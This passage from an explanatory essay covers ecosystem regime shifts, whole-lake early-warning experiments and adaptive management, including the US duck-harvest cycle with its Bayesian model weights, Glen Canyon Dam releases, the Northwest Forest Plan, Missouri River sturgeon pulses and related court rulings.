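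*Should I stay or should I go?*, a model of hunter-gatherers, found a similar trade-off. Foragers who cycle between habitats steady their food supply in the short run but shrink their safe operating space. Carpenter and colleagues give a field example from the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, where farmers concentrated on high-value crops and became good at handling the market and weather swings that affect those crops. The uniform farming made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* draws on research into rice farming in Nepal and Spain to distinguish resilience to one kind of disturbance from general resilience to many. Farmers there had adapted to fairly predictable fluctuations and become vulnerable to slower social and ecological change. This distinction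 complicates any claim that a system is simply "more resilient", because both the Australian and the Nepalese farmers had become more resilient to the disturbances they knew.

Managers who suppress variation also lose information, because they see how the ecosystem behaves only under a narrow set of conditions. The rising variance that can warn of an approaching threshold may be missing from their records because they are cancelling it.

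### Testing early warnings in whole lakes

Ecologists have tested whether such warnings appear in real ecosystems by changing entire lakes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a lake full of minnows and other small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The lake held only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 15 more in each of June and July 2009. By late August 2009 the bass had produced about 1,280 young. The researchers also monitored a nearby lake already dominated by bass, so that they would not mistake the effects of weather on both lakes for the effects of the added fish.

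The researchers expected the bass to push the small fish into hiding and then reduce their numbers, freeing the larger zooplankton to graze the algae. They also expected the food web to become unstable during this change. Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll, the green pigment that indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. In 2009 and early 2010, the variance in the manipulated lake rose far above that of the reference lake, and its measured return rate fell close to zero for weeks at a time, as the theory of slowing recovery predicts. By about mid-August 2010, more than a year after these signals first appeared, the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll.

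The experiment does not show that a year's notice is enough to prevent a shift, because the transition was already under way when the signals appeared and Carpenter and colleagues did not try to stop it. They had also arranged nearly ideal conditions, with slow change, very frequent measurement and a matched lake for comparison. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter said the catch was that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

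The next experiment tested whether a warning could come early enough to be useful. Michael Pace, an environmental scientist at the University of Virginia, led the work reported in *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017). Cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae, form thick and sometimes toxic blooms in fertilised water. The researchers used Peter Lake, a 2.7-hectare lake in Michigan. An earthen dike separates it from Paul Lake, which flows into it and therefore stayed free of the fertiliser. According to *Time scale of resilience loss*, the researchers added nutrients to Peter Lake every day from the start of June 2015, including 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre. They chose in advance the levels of variance and autocorrelation that would count as a warning, and stopped fertilising when the lake exceeded them.

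Algal pigments, oxygen and pH then fell rapidly to levels like those of the unfertilised lake. A third lake, which the researchers kept fertilising, developed a large bloom. Pace told the University of Virginia that the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. The group still concluded that it would be safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes in the first place. That seems right, because few managers can stop the phosphorus from a whole farming district within two weeks.

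It isn't clear that this experiment reversed a regime shift. In the lake equation, a lake that clears as soon as the inflow stops either was still in the clear basin or had no second basin to fall into. To show a lasting shift, the researchers would have had to stop fertilising the lake that bloomed and find that it stayed green.

*Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* reports six whole-lake enrichments. Five led to blooms, and at least one indicator gave warning before each one, with notice that varied from 1 day to 57. In another enrichment experiment, a lake with naturally brown-stained water never developed a cyanobacterial bloom. Its autocorrelation still rose after about two weeks, while its variance did not rise until day 80, so a manager watching autocorrelation alone would have had a false alarm. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues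 (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that differences across a lake's surface can also signal a bloom in advance.

Lakes outside experiments are a harder test of early warning signals, and despite the experimental successes, O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that the signals have limited applicability still stands. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, considers shallow lakes the ecosystem where theory gives the strongest reason to expect such signals. It cites sediment showing that one lake flickered between clear and murky for years before turning murky for good. Such records are persuasive in hindsight, but a manager at the time would have had to recognise the flickering as a warning.

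### How common lasting shifts are

Holling's choice between the two kinds of resilience depends on whether a second stable state exists, so how often lasting shifts occur matters as much as the theory behind them.

Some changes clearly do last. About seven years after bass were first added to Peter Lake, they still dominated it, and Carpenter said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nature's critical warning system* that such a predator is very hard to remove. Canada closed its northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1992, after the stock collapsed. The government lifted the moratorium only in 2024, after its scientists had revised the standard for assessing the stock and moved it out of the lowest category. The official improvement therefore came partly from the revision and partly from growth in the stock.

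The Tyee (2019), a Canadian news site, lists the cod collapse among the disasters that follow attempts to engineer stability, but overfishing is a simpler explanation. Hysteresis would produce the cod's slow recovery. However, a small remnant population that grows slowly would also take decades to recover, even without a second regime, especially if some fishing continued or food was short. These two explanations can't be distinguished by the dates alone.

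Individual cases are also a biased sample, because people write about collapses more than about ecosystems that declined a little and recovered. In 2020 nine researchers tried to reduce this bias by pooling 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured responses of natural communities to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. Each response compared a disturbed site with an undisturbed one. If thresholds are common, responses should become much more scattered at levels of pressure where some systems have crossed a threshold and others have not, and if alternative states are common, responses should fall into separate clusters.

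In 23 of the 36 sets, the response changed as pressure increased. The scatter changed significantly in only eight, and only three of those fitted a threshold: the effects of land use on mammal numbers, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on the respiration of soil microbes. None of the 36 showed separate clusters. In the combined data, the scatter grew only in the top 3.5 per cent of the range of pressures, which the researchers thought could be explained by pressure strong enough to transform any ecosystem. They found large responses to even the weakest pressures, and warned that waiting for a threshold leads people to underestimate the damage done below it.

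The researchers also ran the same tests on simulated data that contained thresholds, which showed the limits of their result. The tests found the thresholds when there was little noise, but the test for clusters failed almost completely when noise was moderate. The researchers accepted that thresholds might exist undetected, but argued that a threshold nobody can locate is no use for setting limits. They also objected to the criticism that the experiments were too short, because critics could say that about an experiment of any length.

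In 2021, four defenders of threshold thinking, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, pointed out that pooling lakes, forests and reefs with different thresholds obscures all of those thresholds, and that this does not undermine the evidence from particular ecosystems where people have observed a shift. They agreed that it is difficult to predict where a specific threshold lies. But they argued that knowing one may exist is useful anyway, and cited experiments in which people sharing a resource or playing climate negotiators showed more restraint when they knew there was a threshold. They added that a safe limit need not depend on a threshold, since people can set it at the level of damage they are willing to accept.

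Ecologists who study lake mud and other sediments raise a different objection, that most experiments are too short to detect a reorganisation. *Special feature*, a collection of studies based on long-term records, reports several ecosystems that reorganised in response to outside changes. Such records cover enough time but are again open to selection bias. Newer field experiments give mixed results. *Plant–Soil Relationships Diminish Under Major Versus Moderate Climate Change in Subalpine Grasslands* reports that the links between plants, soil nutrients and microbes shifted under moderate climate change and weakened sharply under severe change, while plant productivity did not collapse. The researchers call this an initial data point because they sampled too seldom to follow the change as it happened.

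The two sides disagree less about the facts than about who should carry the burden of proof. The pooled data make it hard to maintain that most ecosystems under pressure have a detectable threshold. They are much weaker evidence about whether changes last, because comparisons made while the pressure continues mostly can't show what happens when it stops. An ecosystem can change gradually and still fail to recover, as the salmon stocks did, or change abruptly and return along the same path, like a lake with a steep but reversible response. Finding out whether a change in a given lake or forest will last would mean removing the pressure and waiting. In 2011, Carpenter and colleagues named reversibility as a key question for the next round of field experiments.

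## How adaptive management works

Adaptive management is a way of organising decisions about an ecosystem so that each one yields evidence for the next. Few agencies can take the pressure off a lake or a forest and wait to see whether it recovers. They have to set this year's catch or spraying without knowing how the ecosystem will respond. Holling edited an early book on adaptive management, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, in 1978. In the same year, the fisheries scientists Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn were the first to write of "adaptive resources management".

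According to Williams and Brown's *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* (2018), adaptive management is founded on the idea that people seldom if ever fully understand the natural systems they manage, which limits how well they manage them. Much of what they don't know is how the system responds to management, and that is hard to learn without intervening. In 1986 Walters compared the task to an engineering problem called dual control, in which an operator has to steer a system while still learning how it works. These goals can conflict, because the action that steers best today may teach the operator nothing.

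Williams and Brown (2013) point out in *Adaptive Management* that an agency that keeps a system steady by correcting every deviation from a chosen state can't separate the effects of its own actions from those of the environment.

### The difference from trial and error

Agencies use the term "adaptive management" for almost any flexible management, including trial and error, or monitoring followed by adjustment. Suppose a count of ducks drops from 9 million to 8 million after a long hunting season in a dry year. A manager working by trial and error decides that the long season failed and tries something else. A manager who monitors and adjusts shortens the season because numbers are down. Either response may be right, but neither manager has learned whether hunting or drought caused the decline.

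Before the season, an adaptive manager writes down the rival explanations and works out what each predicts. If hunting barely matters, drought alone might bring the count down to 8.1 million. If hunting matters a great deal, drought and hunting together might bring it down to 7.2 million. A count of 8 million would favour the first explanation and give the manager a reason to keep the season long despite the decline.

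*Governing for Learning*, a preprint that Johnson and Pine posted on 19 June 2026, makes this deliberate reduction of uncertainty the defining feature of adaptive management. Managers need rival hypotheses, actions that can test them against each other, monitoring to check the predictions, and a way to change later policy in response to the results. An agency with clear objectives, good data and a computer model can still fall short if it treats its only model as correct. Williams and Brown also found that many managers believe monitoring is enough to make a project adaptive, and that the method had produced relatively few successes in forty years.

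### One turn of the cycle

The United States has set its duck hunting rules by adaptive management since 1995. According to the DU Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 9*, the programme grew out of concern for duck numbers and frustration with how the government set seasons in the late 1980s. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service repeats the same cycle every year.

The cycle needs an objective, so that managers can rank the possible outcomes. For mallards, the most heavily hunted species, the objective is to maximise the total harvest over the long term. This protects the population to some extent, since a population that dies out yields no harvest. For many years the Service also gave less value to any harvest that it expected to leave the mallard population below a target in the North American Waterfowl Management Plan, a separate conservation agreement.

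The cycle also needs a short list of actions. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service chooses between three sets of hunting rules and a closed season. The table, from the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), gives the season lengths and daily limits for the Mississippi Flyway, one of the four migration corridors for which the Service sets rules. It also gives the hunting losses the Service expects.

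| Option | Season | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected share of adult male mallards killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 11.1% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 9.4% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 5.5% |
| Closed | none | none | 0.9% |

The last figure is above zero because Canadians would go on hunting.

Managers can't do much about changeable weather, hunters' luck or errors in counting, but they can reduce their ignorance of duck biology. For mallards that breed in the middle of the continent, biologists disagreed about whether hunting deaths are additive, meaning they add to natural deaths, or compensatory, meaning hunters mostly kill birds that would have died anyway. They also disagreed about whether reproduction depends strongly or weakly on density, meaning how much breeding success falls as ducks become more numerous. Combining the two disagreements gave four rival models.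 A population with compensatory deaths and strong density dependence can withstand heavy hunting because it makes up its losses easily. One with additive deaths and weak density dependence can withstand the least.

Each model has a weight, the probability that the managers currently give it. A computer combines the models according to their weights and works out the best rules for every combination of mallard numbers and prairie ponds, where many of the ducks breed. The managers look up the year's counts in this table. For the 2025 season, with 5 million ponds and liberal rules the year before, the table listed liberal rules at 5.25 million mallards or more, moderate rules at 5 million, restrictive rules from 4.25 to 4.75 million and a closed season at 4 million or fewer. The Service had counted 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so it recommended liberal rules.

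Once the Service has chosen the rules, each model predicts how many mallards will breed the following spring. Aerial surveys, questionnaires and leg bands that hunters report provide the actual figures. The Service raises the weight of the models that came close, lowers the weight of the others, and starts again with the new weights.

The cycle depends on the survey. When the pandemic stopped the survey in 2020 and 2021, the Service kept the 2019 weights and used predicted numbers in place of a count. Even in a normal year, the newest spring count is more than a year old when hunting starts, because the Service now sets each season's rules the previous autumn.

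### Updating the weights

The update follows Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence:

new weight of a model = (old weight × L) / (sum of old weight × L over all the models)

L, the likelihood, measures how well the model predicted the count. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and s is the same for every model, then

L = exp(−(count − prediction)² / 2s²)

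Suppose two models start with equal weights of 0.5. Model A predicts 8.0 million birds and model B predicts 9.0 million, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 million, and the count is 8.2 million. Model A missed by 0.2 million, so its likelihood is exp(−0.08), or 0.923. Model B missed by 0.8 million, so its likelihood is exp(−1.28), or 0.278. Model A's new weight is 0.923 / (0.923 + 0.278), or about 0.77, and model B's is about 0.23.

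The managers' combined prediction would have been 8.5 million under the old weights, and would now be about 8.2 million if both models made the same predictions again. Model B keeps nearly a quarter of the weight because a miss of 0.8 million is not very unusual when the standard deviation is 0.5 million. It could regain weight if it predicted better in later years.

The rule compares the models only with one another. If the count had been 10.5 million, model B would have missed by three standard deviations and model A by five. Both would look wrong, yet the rule would give model B a weight of more than 0.999. Managers therefore have to check the size of the errors as well as the weights.

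Something like this happened early in the programme. The weights changed little until 1999, when all four models underestimated how much the population had grown since the previous year. The Service thought every model might be missing an important influence. It revised the models extensively in 2002, partly because its estimates of survival and reproduction appeared to be too high.

### How the weights moved

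The table adds up the weights of the models that share each hypothesis. The 2005 figures come from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* and the 2008 figures from the *2008 AHM report*.

| Year | Hunting deaths are additive | Reproduction depends weakly on density |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2005 | 58% | 91% |
| 2008 | 62% | 85% |
| 2019 | 72% | over 99% |

The evidence on reproduction became strong within ten years, but the evidence on hunting, which managers can control, was still fairly weak after twenty-four. Both moved towards the hypotheses under which ducks tolerate less hunting, and Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, reported that this shift had led to a more conservative harvest policy than in the programme's early years. The Service warned, however, that a model can predict well for reasons that have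 little to do with the biology it represents.

By the 2024 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had replaced the four models with a single one (*Adaptive Harvest Management*, 2023). The new model estimates the effect of hunting on survival and the strength of density dependence from counts and band returns. The yearly update still follows Bayes' rule, but managers no longer have to choose between extremes when the truth may lie in between.

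### Passive and active learning

The duck programme is passive. Each year the managers choose the rules that look best under the current weights, and learning is a by-product. In active adaptive management, managers also consider the value of information when choosing an action. They might impose a shorter season in some years, even when the models favour a long one, to find out whether more ducks survive.

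The active form gives up something now, in this case some hunting, for better decisions later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better those decisions would be. Johnson (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, calculated that for mallards the passive form should do nearly as well as the best active one, given the models, objectives and hunting rules then in use. One reason may be that a single moderate season would be a weak experiment. According to the table of options, moderate rules should reduce the share of adult males killed only from 11.1 to 9.4 per cent, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in each figure.

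Passive learning has limited what the Service knows. It chose liberal rules for mid-continent mallards every year from 1998, and by 2024 it had no experience of moderate or restrictive rules as they are now defined. It estimates their effects from older data, assuming that they would fall short of the original predictions by the same proportion as the liberal rules did. This lack of variation probably also helps explain why the hunting question took so long to shift. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group, expected the Service to recommend liberal rules again for 2027–28.

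Passive learning has still corrected some mistakes. In 2002 the Service let seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later, and expected this to raise the share of mallards killed by about 15 per cent. By 2024 it estimated the increase at about 4 per cent. The Service strongly cautioned that reliable conclusions about the change would need an experiment with controls and random assignment.

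### Learning about the goal

Managers don't question the objective during the yearly cycle, but they can also learn that they have chosen the wrong objective, the wrong list of actions or the wrong people to consult. Writers on the subject call the yearly kind of learning single-loop and this kind double-loop. Williams and Brown give the example of alligators in Florida. Managers there first aimed to avoid a decline, but the population grew and the public complained about nuisance animals, so they changed the aim to keeping numbers within 25 per cent of their 1980s level. Better counts would not have led them to this new aim, because the change came from what people wanted.

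Similarly, the duck managers came to see that maximising the harvest was a poor measure of what hunters valued, which, according to Johnson and Pine, was taking part and enjoying it. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, had already called unresolved value judgements the greatest threat to the programme, because managers could not agree on how to value and divide the harvest. Twenty years into the programme, Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, concluded that it had made managers much more aware of social values, trade-offs and attitudes to risk.

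The formal goal has changed less than the thinking about it. The Service still calculates the mid-continent rules to maximise long-term harvest, though by the 2025 season its stated objective no longer included the reduction for when the population falls below its target. A newer scheme for eastern mallards aims for a large harvest, but also for as many liberal seasons, as few closed seasons and as few rule changes as possible.

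The cycle can therefore serve either of Holling's aims. Maximising a harvest is an efficiency goal, though it also requires that the ducks persist. A manager who cared most about how large a shock the population could absorb could use the same cycle with that objective instead, and might choose different rules from the same models.

Triple-loop learning, which Johnson and Pine define as changing the institutions that make the decisions, is rarer. Other writers use the term for rethinking underlying values. A 2012 revision of the waterfowl plan called for managers to combine decisions about hunting and habitat, which different authorities make. Johnson and Pine report working groups and new bridging organisations but no fundamental restructuring. Johnson has written about the programme since before it began, which makes the criticism more credible. A change in August 2026 had another purpose.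 The Service will now issue the yearly rules through memoranda instead of full federal rulemaking. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) describes this as a cut in red tape. The yearly review of the biological data continues.

### Seven questions to ask first

Duck hunting suits adaptive management unusually well. Johnson and Pine list seven questions, taken from earlier Interior Department guidance, for identifying problems that adaptive management doesn't suit. They advise considering another approach if the answer to any question is no.

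1. Does the decision maker have legal authority over the problem? An agency without it can learn what works and be unable to do it. Johnson and Pine make a related point about problems in which several decision makers pursue their own agendas, because nobody then has enough control to carry out a plan.

2. Does the decision recur? Learning pays off only in a later decision. Repetition in space can replace repetition in time, as when an agency treats one stretch of forest, studies the result and then treats the next.

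3. Can the people involved reconcile their values well enough to agree on a measurable objective? Monitoring can settle a dispute about what an action will do, but it can't settle one about what people should want. Without an agreed objective, the same result may count as success for one group and failure for another.

4. Can the managers list the possible choices? They need a limited set so that they can predict the consequences of each and compare them. A new and different action every year would also make it hard to tell which feature of it caused the result.

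5. Can scientists build plausible models of how the system will respond, and say how uncertain they are? The uncertainty has to affect the choice. If every model recommends the same action, finding out which is right improves nothing. The method also fails when uncertainty is so deep that nobody knows what the possibilities are, because the true explanation may not be among the models.

6. Can monitoring show the state of the system, test the predictions and measure progress towards the objective? These are separate jobs. A count of ducks shows managers which rules apply this year, but without last year's predictions it can't tell them which model to trust.

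7. Can the managers change their decisions in the light of what they learn? A law, a long contract or an industry that has come to depend on the current policy, as New Brunswick's mills did on spraying, can prevent this.

None of the seven questions directly covers whether a mistake could destroy the system or the managers' ability to act on it. The question about recurrence presupposes that it could not, since a decision can recur only if something is left to manage.

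## What happened when agencies tried adaptive management

The duck programme has repeated its cycle for three decades, but it is an exception. By 2010 adaptive management had spread widely through American resource agencies. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, the law professors Ruhl and Fischman (2010) found it in everything from routine permits to presidential proclamations. Several researchers have tried to count how many people who used the term were also practising it.

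### Counting the attempts

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management. Only 61, under 5 per cent, explicitly claimed to carry it out. Those 61 described 54 separate projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data to support them. Even these 13 varied widely in whether they referred to an underlying model, continued monitoring or compared alternative actions. Most of the projects were also short.

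Another team read 187 papers published in 2009 and found a similar shortage. More than half recommended adaptive management, mostly in a brief remark, but only fifteen reported doing it. Those fifteen described, on average, fewer than five of the eight steps that the team had drawn from the founding books. The steps they most often left out were involving outsiders and repeating the cycle, though some projects were too young to have repeated it. Nine of the fifteen reported success and one reported failure, but none compared its results with what another way of managing would have achieved.

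Walters, who helped found adaptive management, reported in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997) that he had taken part in 25 planning exercises over twenty years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed, with adequate controls and replication. In two other cases the planners could not find a practical experiment to run. The remaining sixteen had either vanished without a product or were stuck in endless refinement of their models.

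The literature searches miss agencies that do the work but never write it up for a journal. They also depend on what authors call their projects, and the people who ran a project usually decide whether it succeeded. Walters's tally includes attempts that came to nothing, which the searches lack because plans that are never carried out rarely lead to an article. But it covers only his own cases, and he applied a strict standard. He and his colleagues treated "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms, so the duck programme, whose managers learn without experimenting, would not have passed.

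The counts are good evidence that published examples of the full cycle are rare, but they are poor evidence of how well the method works when followed, because so few agencies have followed it. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, concluded that it had so far been more influential as an idea than as a practical way to understand ecosystems, and in 2026 Johnson and Pine still wrote that agencies rarely realise its potential. Three large American programmes show in more detail where the cycle stopped.

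### Floods and cold water at Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, just upstream of the Grand Canyon, has held back the Colorado River since 1963. Its reservoir, Lake Powell, traps the sand that used to replenish the beaches and sandbars downstream. Tributaries below the dam still carry sand into the river, but the spring floods that used to lift it onto the banks no longer come.

In the spring of 1996 the operators of Glen Canyon Dam released 45,000 cubic feet of water per second for a week, about half the size of a typical spring flood before the dam. Scientists had assumed that tributary sand built up on the riverbed over several years, and that a flood could pick it up at any time. Sandbars did grow within days, but much of the new sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, and later measurements showed that the river carried most tributary sand away within weeks or months. A flood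 run at the wrong time could therefore use up sand that the canyon needed.

The scientists proposed releasing floods soon after a tributary had delivered sand. The operators tried this in 2004 and, with a much larger supply of sand, in 2008. In 2012 the Department of the Interior, whose Bureau of Reclamation runs the dam, adopted a protocol that allowed a flood whenever enough sand had arrived. The operators released five more floods by 2018 and another in 2023. The bars grew after the floods and eroded again between them.

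This is close to what Holling and Walters had in mind. The managers used floods to test an assumption that could fail, and the measurements led them to change the timing of later floods. They had no comparable canyon to use as a control, but the sand budget gave them a fairly direct check. The floods could not settle how often the government would be willing to give up electricity to run them, since the water bypasses the turbines. In the autumn of 2021 enough sand had arrived for a flood, but managers decided against one because the reservoir was so low.

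The low reservoir then caused a different problem by letting smallmouth bass into the river below the dam. The bass, a sport fish introduced to Lake Powell in the 1980s, live in the warm water near the lake's surface. As the lake fell, that water reached the turbine intakes, and the bass passed through the dam. They breed in the river if it is warm enough, and they threaten the humpback chub, a protected native fish.

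In 2024 and 2025 the Bureau released cold water from deep in the lake to cool the river below. Officials judged that these "cool mix" flows had prevented the bass from spawning, according to Krystal 93's *Officials will not release cool water from a Colorado River reservoir* (2026). The Bureau considers recommending such a release when the river's average daily temperature stays above about 60°F (15.5°C) for three consecutive days. By August 2026 the river below the dam was about 69°F and had regularly exceeded the threshold for more than a month.

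The Bureau decided against a release, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns under already strained system conditions" in an email quoted in the Associated Press article *Feds say no Lake Powell cool water releases this year* (2026). The deep outlets have no turbines, and the utilities that buy the dam's power said they would have had to spend millions of dollars on replacement electricity. The Bureau said it would instead remove bass, alter the backwaters where they breed and develop permanent structural solutions. Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reported more broadly that scientific thresholds for environmental and recreational releases had been met but the administration had decided against them.

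This was a hard year to give up electricity because Lake Powell was about 23 per cent full and the snowpack that feeds the Colorado was the worst on record. Still, the Bureau had evidence that the action worked and a threshold for considering it, and neither determined its decision.

The summer without a release could serve as an unplanned comparison. If bass bred successfully in 2026 after failing to in 2024 and 2025, the case for the cold water would be stronger. But this would be weaker evidence than a planned comparison, because the lake was also lower, which may have let more bass through the dam.

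On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) issued operating rules for 2027 and 2028, within a framework that will guide later rules for ten years. The rules aim to keep Lake Powell from falling below 3,510 feet above sea level, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*. That is twenty feet above the lowest level at which the turbines can run. Short-term rules give the department regular chances to change course, but they don't require it to test its assumptions about the river.

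In December 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, sued the Bureau and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service over the new river operations. The group's own account, *Lawsuit Challenges Failure to Protect Grand Canyon’s Imperiled Fish* (2026), describes a 2024 addition to the dam's operating plan that called for the cool flows, and accuses the Bureau of abandoning them. The group wants measures that a court can enforce.

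### Experimental areas in the Northwest forests

The Northwest Forest Plan took effect in 1994, after a long conflict over logging and endangered species. It covered 24 million acres (9.7 million hectares) of federal land in Washington, Oregon and northern California. The planners knew that most forest research had been done on single stands of trees and that its findings might not hold for whole watersheds, so they made learning part of the plan. They also had to avoid further harming species that were already in trouble.

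The Northwest Forest Plan put about 80 per cent of its region in reserves and set restrictive standards for what managers could do. About 6 per cent went to ten "adaptive management areas", spread across different kinds of forest and community. Managers there were supposed to have latitude to experiment and test the plan's standards, according to *Adaptive Management of Natural Resources*, a review for the U.S. Forest Service (Stankey, Clark and Bormann, 2005). What they learned could then confirm the rules for the whole region or lead to new ones.

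One of the areas, Goosenest in northern California, produced a field experiment. Researchers divided the forest into twenty plots of 40 hectares and assigned five to each of three treatments and five to an untreated control, to see whether thinning, with or without fire, could speed the development of old-forest conditions. Most of the areas did much less. A 2003 evaluation found that successful examples were still hard to find, and attributed this to rules that stifled innovation, heavier workloads on smaller budgets, and a lack of leadership. The plan's regional standards went largely untested.

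The restrictive standards also applied inside the experimental areas, so a manager who wanted to test whether a standard was necessary first had to obey it or get an exception. The planners' caution was reasonable, given how little they knew about the remaining old forest, but it made the rules they were least sure of the hardest to test. It also let an agency comply with the plan without running any experiments.

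### Spring pulses on the Missouri

In the Missouri River recovery programme, the agency made a different mistake by acting before it had written down what it was trying to find out. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers runs six large dams on the river for flood control, navigation, power and water supply. In 2000 federal biologists concluded that these operations endangered two species of bird and the pallid sturgeon, a long-lived fish whose young rarely survived in the wild. Among other measures, they called for higher water in spring, on the theory that sturgeon needed it as a cue to spawn.

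The Corps released a few modest pulses between 2006 and 2009. In 2011 an independent panel of scientists concluded that the pulses, as designed, were unnecessary as a spawning cue, because the fish spawned without them. The panel also advised the Corps to lay out the competing explanations for the sturgeon's decline and assess the evidence for each. Scientists did so over the following years, and their focus moved from spawning to what happens to the larvae after they hatch. The Corps' 2018 plan relied mainly on building habitat, but allowed for one test release about a decade later if the role of spring flows was still unclear.

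Evidence did change a decision, although the pulses were a poor experiment. They were small and few, and there was no alternative hypothesis that a bad result would have supported. Sturgeon also take many years to mature, so even a good experiment on their numbers would take longer than several budget cycles. Managers can study spawning and larval survival sooner, but these are only steps toward a recovered population.

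Congress had authorised a committee of federal, state, tribal and private representatives to advise the programme. Johnson and Pine credit the committee with improving representation and bringing in social and economic concerns, and the independent science review with building enough trust to move the recommendations forward. But some participants also worked outside the formal process to restrict what the recovery programme could do. Johnson and Pine conclude that participation is necessary, but that the process also needs clear authority and the ability to survive such political manoeuvres.

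### What the courts found

American courts have examined adaptive management because people sue agencies over their plans. Agencies, Ruhl and Fischman argue, lost part of the theory at each step towards practice. Scientists on a National Research Council committee had set out eight stages, from defining the problem to evaluating the results, and on that committee's account managers in the Klamath River basin had mostly put off action or reacted to crises instead. Federal agencies, rather than adding detail to the stages, condensed them into the slogan "learning while doing". Ruhl and Fischman call the result "a/m-lite", which looks more like ad hoc contingency planning than like planned learning. (Ruhl had sat on the Klamath committee, as he disclosed.)

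Judges often endorsed adaptive management in principle but were disappointed by the plan in front of them. Ruhl and Fischman found that large-scale plans survived court review more often than small ones, and that the method fits well with studying a whole region's environmental impacts once and then adding shorter site studies. They also found that even a carefully designed adaptive procedure could not replace proof that a plan would meet legal standards.

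In a 2007 California case, a judge reviewed a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small threatened fish, from pumps that supplied water to farms and cities. Under the plan, signs of danger to the fish triggered a meeting of experts, who could recommend less pumping, but managers were free to refuse. The judge accepted that the agency could use adaptive management, but held that this version was unlawful because it had no definite, enforceable standards.

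Agencies can make the commitments the law requires and still keep the freedom to change that adaptive management needs. The duck programme's table, in which a given count leads to a given recommendation, shows that a rule can be fixed in advance and still change as the evidence changes. The smelt plan failed both legally and as adaptive management because it didn't specify what would happen at a given level of danger. This left the fish poorly protected and gave the managers no prediction to check. The temperature threshold at Glen Canyon was closer to the smelt plan, because crossing it only led the Bureau to consider a release.

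Court cases are a skewed sample because they include only plans that someone disliked enough to challenge, and judges decide whether a plan is lawful, not whether it works. Ruhl and Fischman also noted that there were still few court opinions. They thought agencies could not practise the full theory of adaptive management without more money and clearer standards from Congress, which they did not expect soon. But they were fairly hopeful that the light version could work if agencies committed themselves to real criteria and stopped using it to avoid burdensome procedures.

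### Technical explanations

Some of the difficulty lies in the ecosystems themselves. Walters described the problem of modeling water, which moves and mixes over minutes and hours, together with fish populations, which respond over years. A model that follows both runs too slowly for managers to play with, and he thought such play was essential for understanding a complex model and searching for better policies.

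Adding detail to the models does not solve this. A fish model estimates the number of young fish by multiplying the eggs per adult by the survival rates of eggs, fry and juveniles. If each of those four numbers is 20 per cent too high, the forecast is about double the true figure. Splitting survival into more stages adds more numbers to estimate, each from less data. Walters recalled an agency representative who called the workshop's models "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. In seven of his stalled cases, the participants kept investing heavily in data and complex simulations instead of running an experiment.

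Small experiments can mislead too. In the 1970s Walters and Hilborn proposed cutting the catch of sockeye salmon across the whole Fraser River in British Columbia, to see whether the stocks would rebuild to much higher levels. Government biologists preferred to raise the number of spawning fish at one or a few sites, which would cost the fishery much less. Walters and Hilborn objected that such a test would not show whether crowded fish spread out and recolonised empty spawning grounds, as they had seen pink salmon do on the same river. A landslide early in the twentieth century had almost eliminated them from the upper basin, but a few thousand appeared in one upstream tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning.

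Large experiments have the opposite problem, because other things change while they run. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed thousands of rainbow trout from part of the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon to see whether the trout were keeping humpback chub numbers down. Chub numbers rose, but drought lowered Lake Powell and warmed the river over the same years, and trout also declined in a stretch where nobody had removed them. The managers could not be sure that the removals had caused the increase in chub.

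### Institutional explanations

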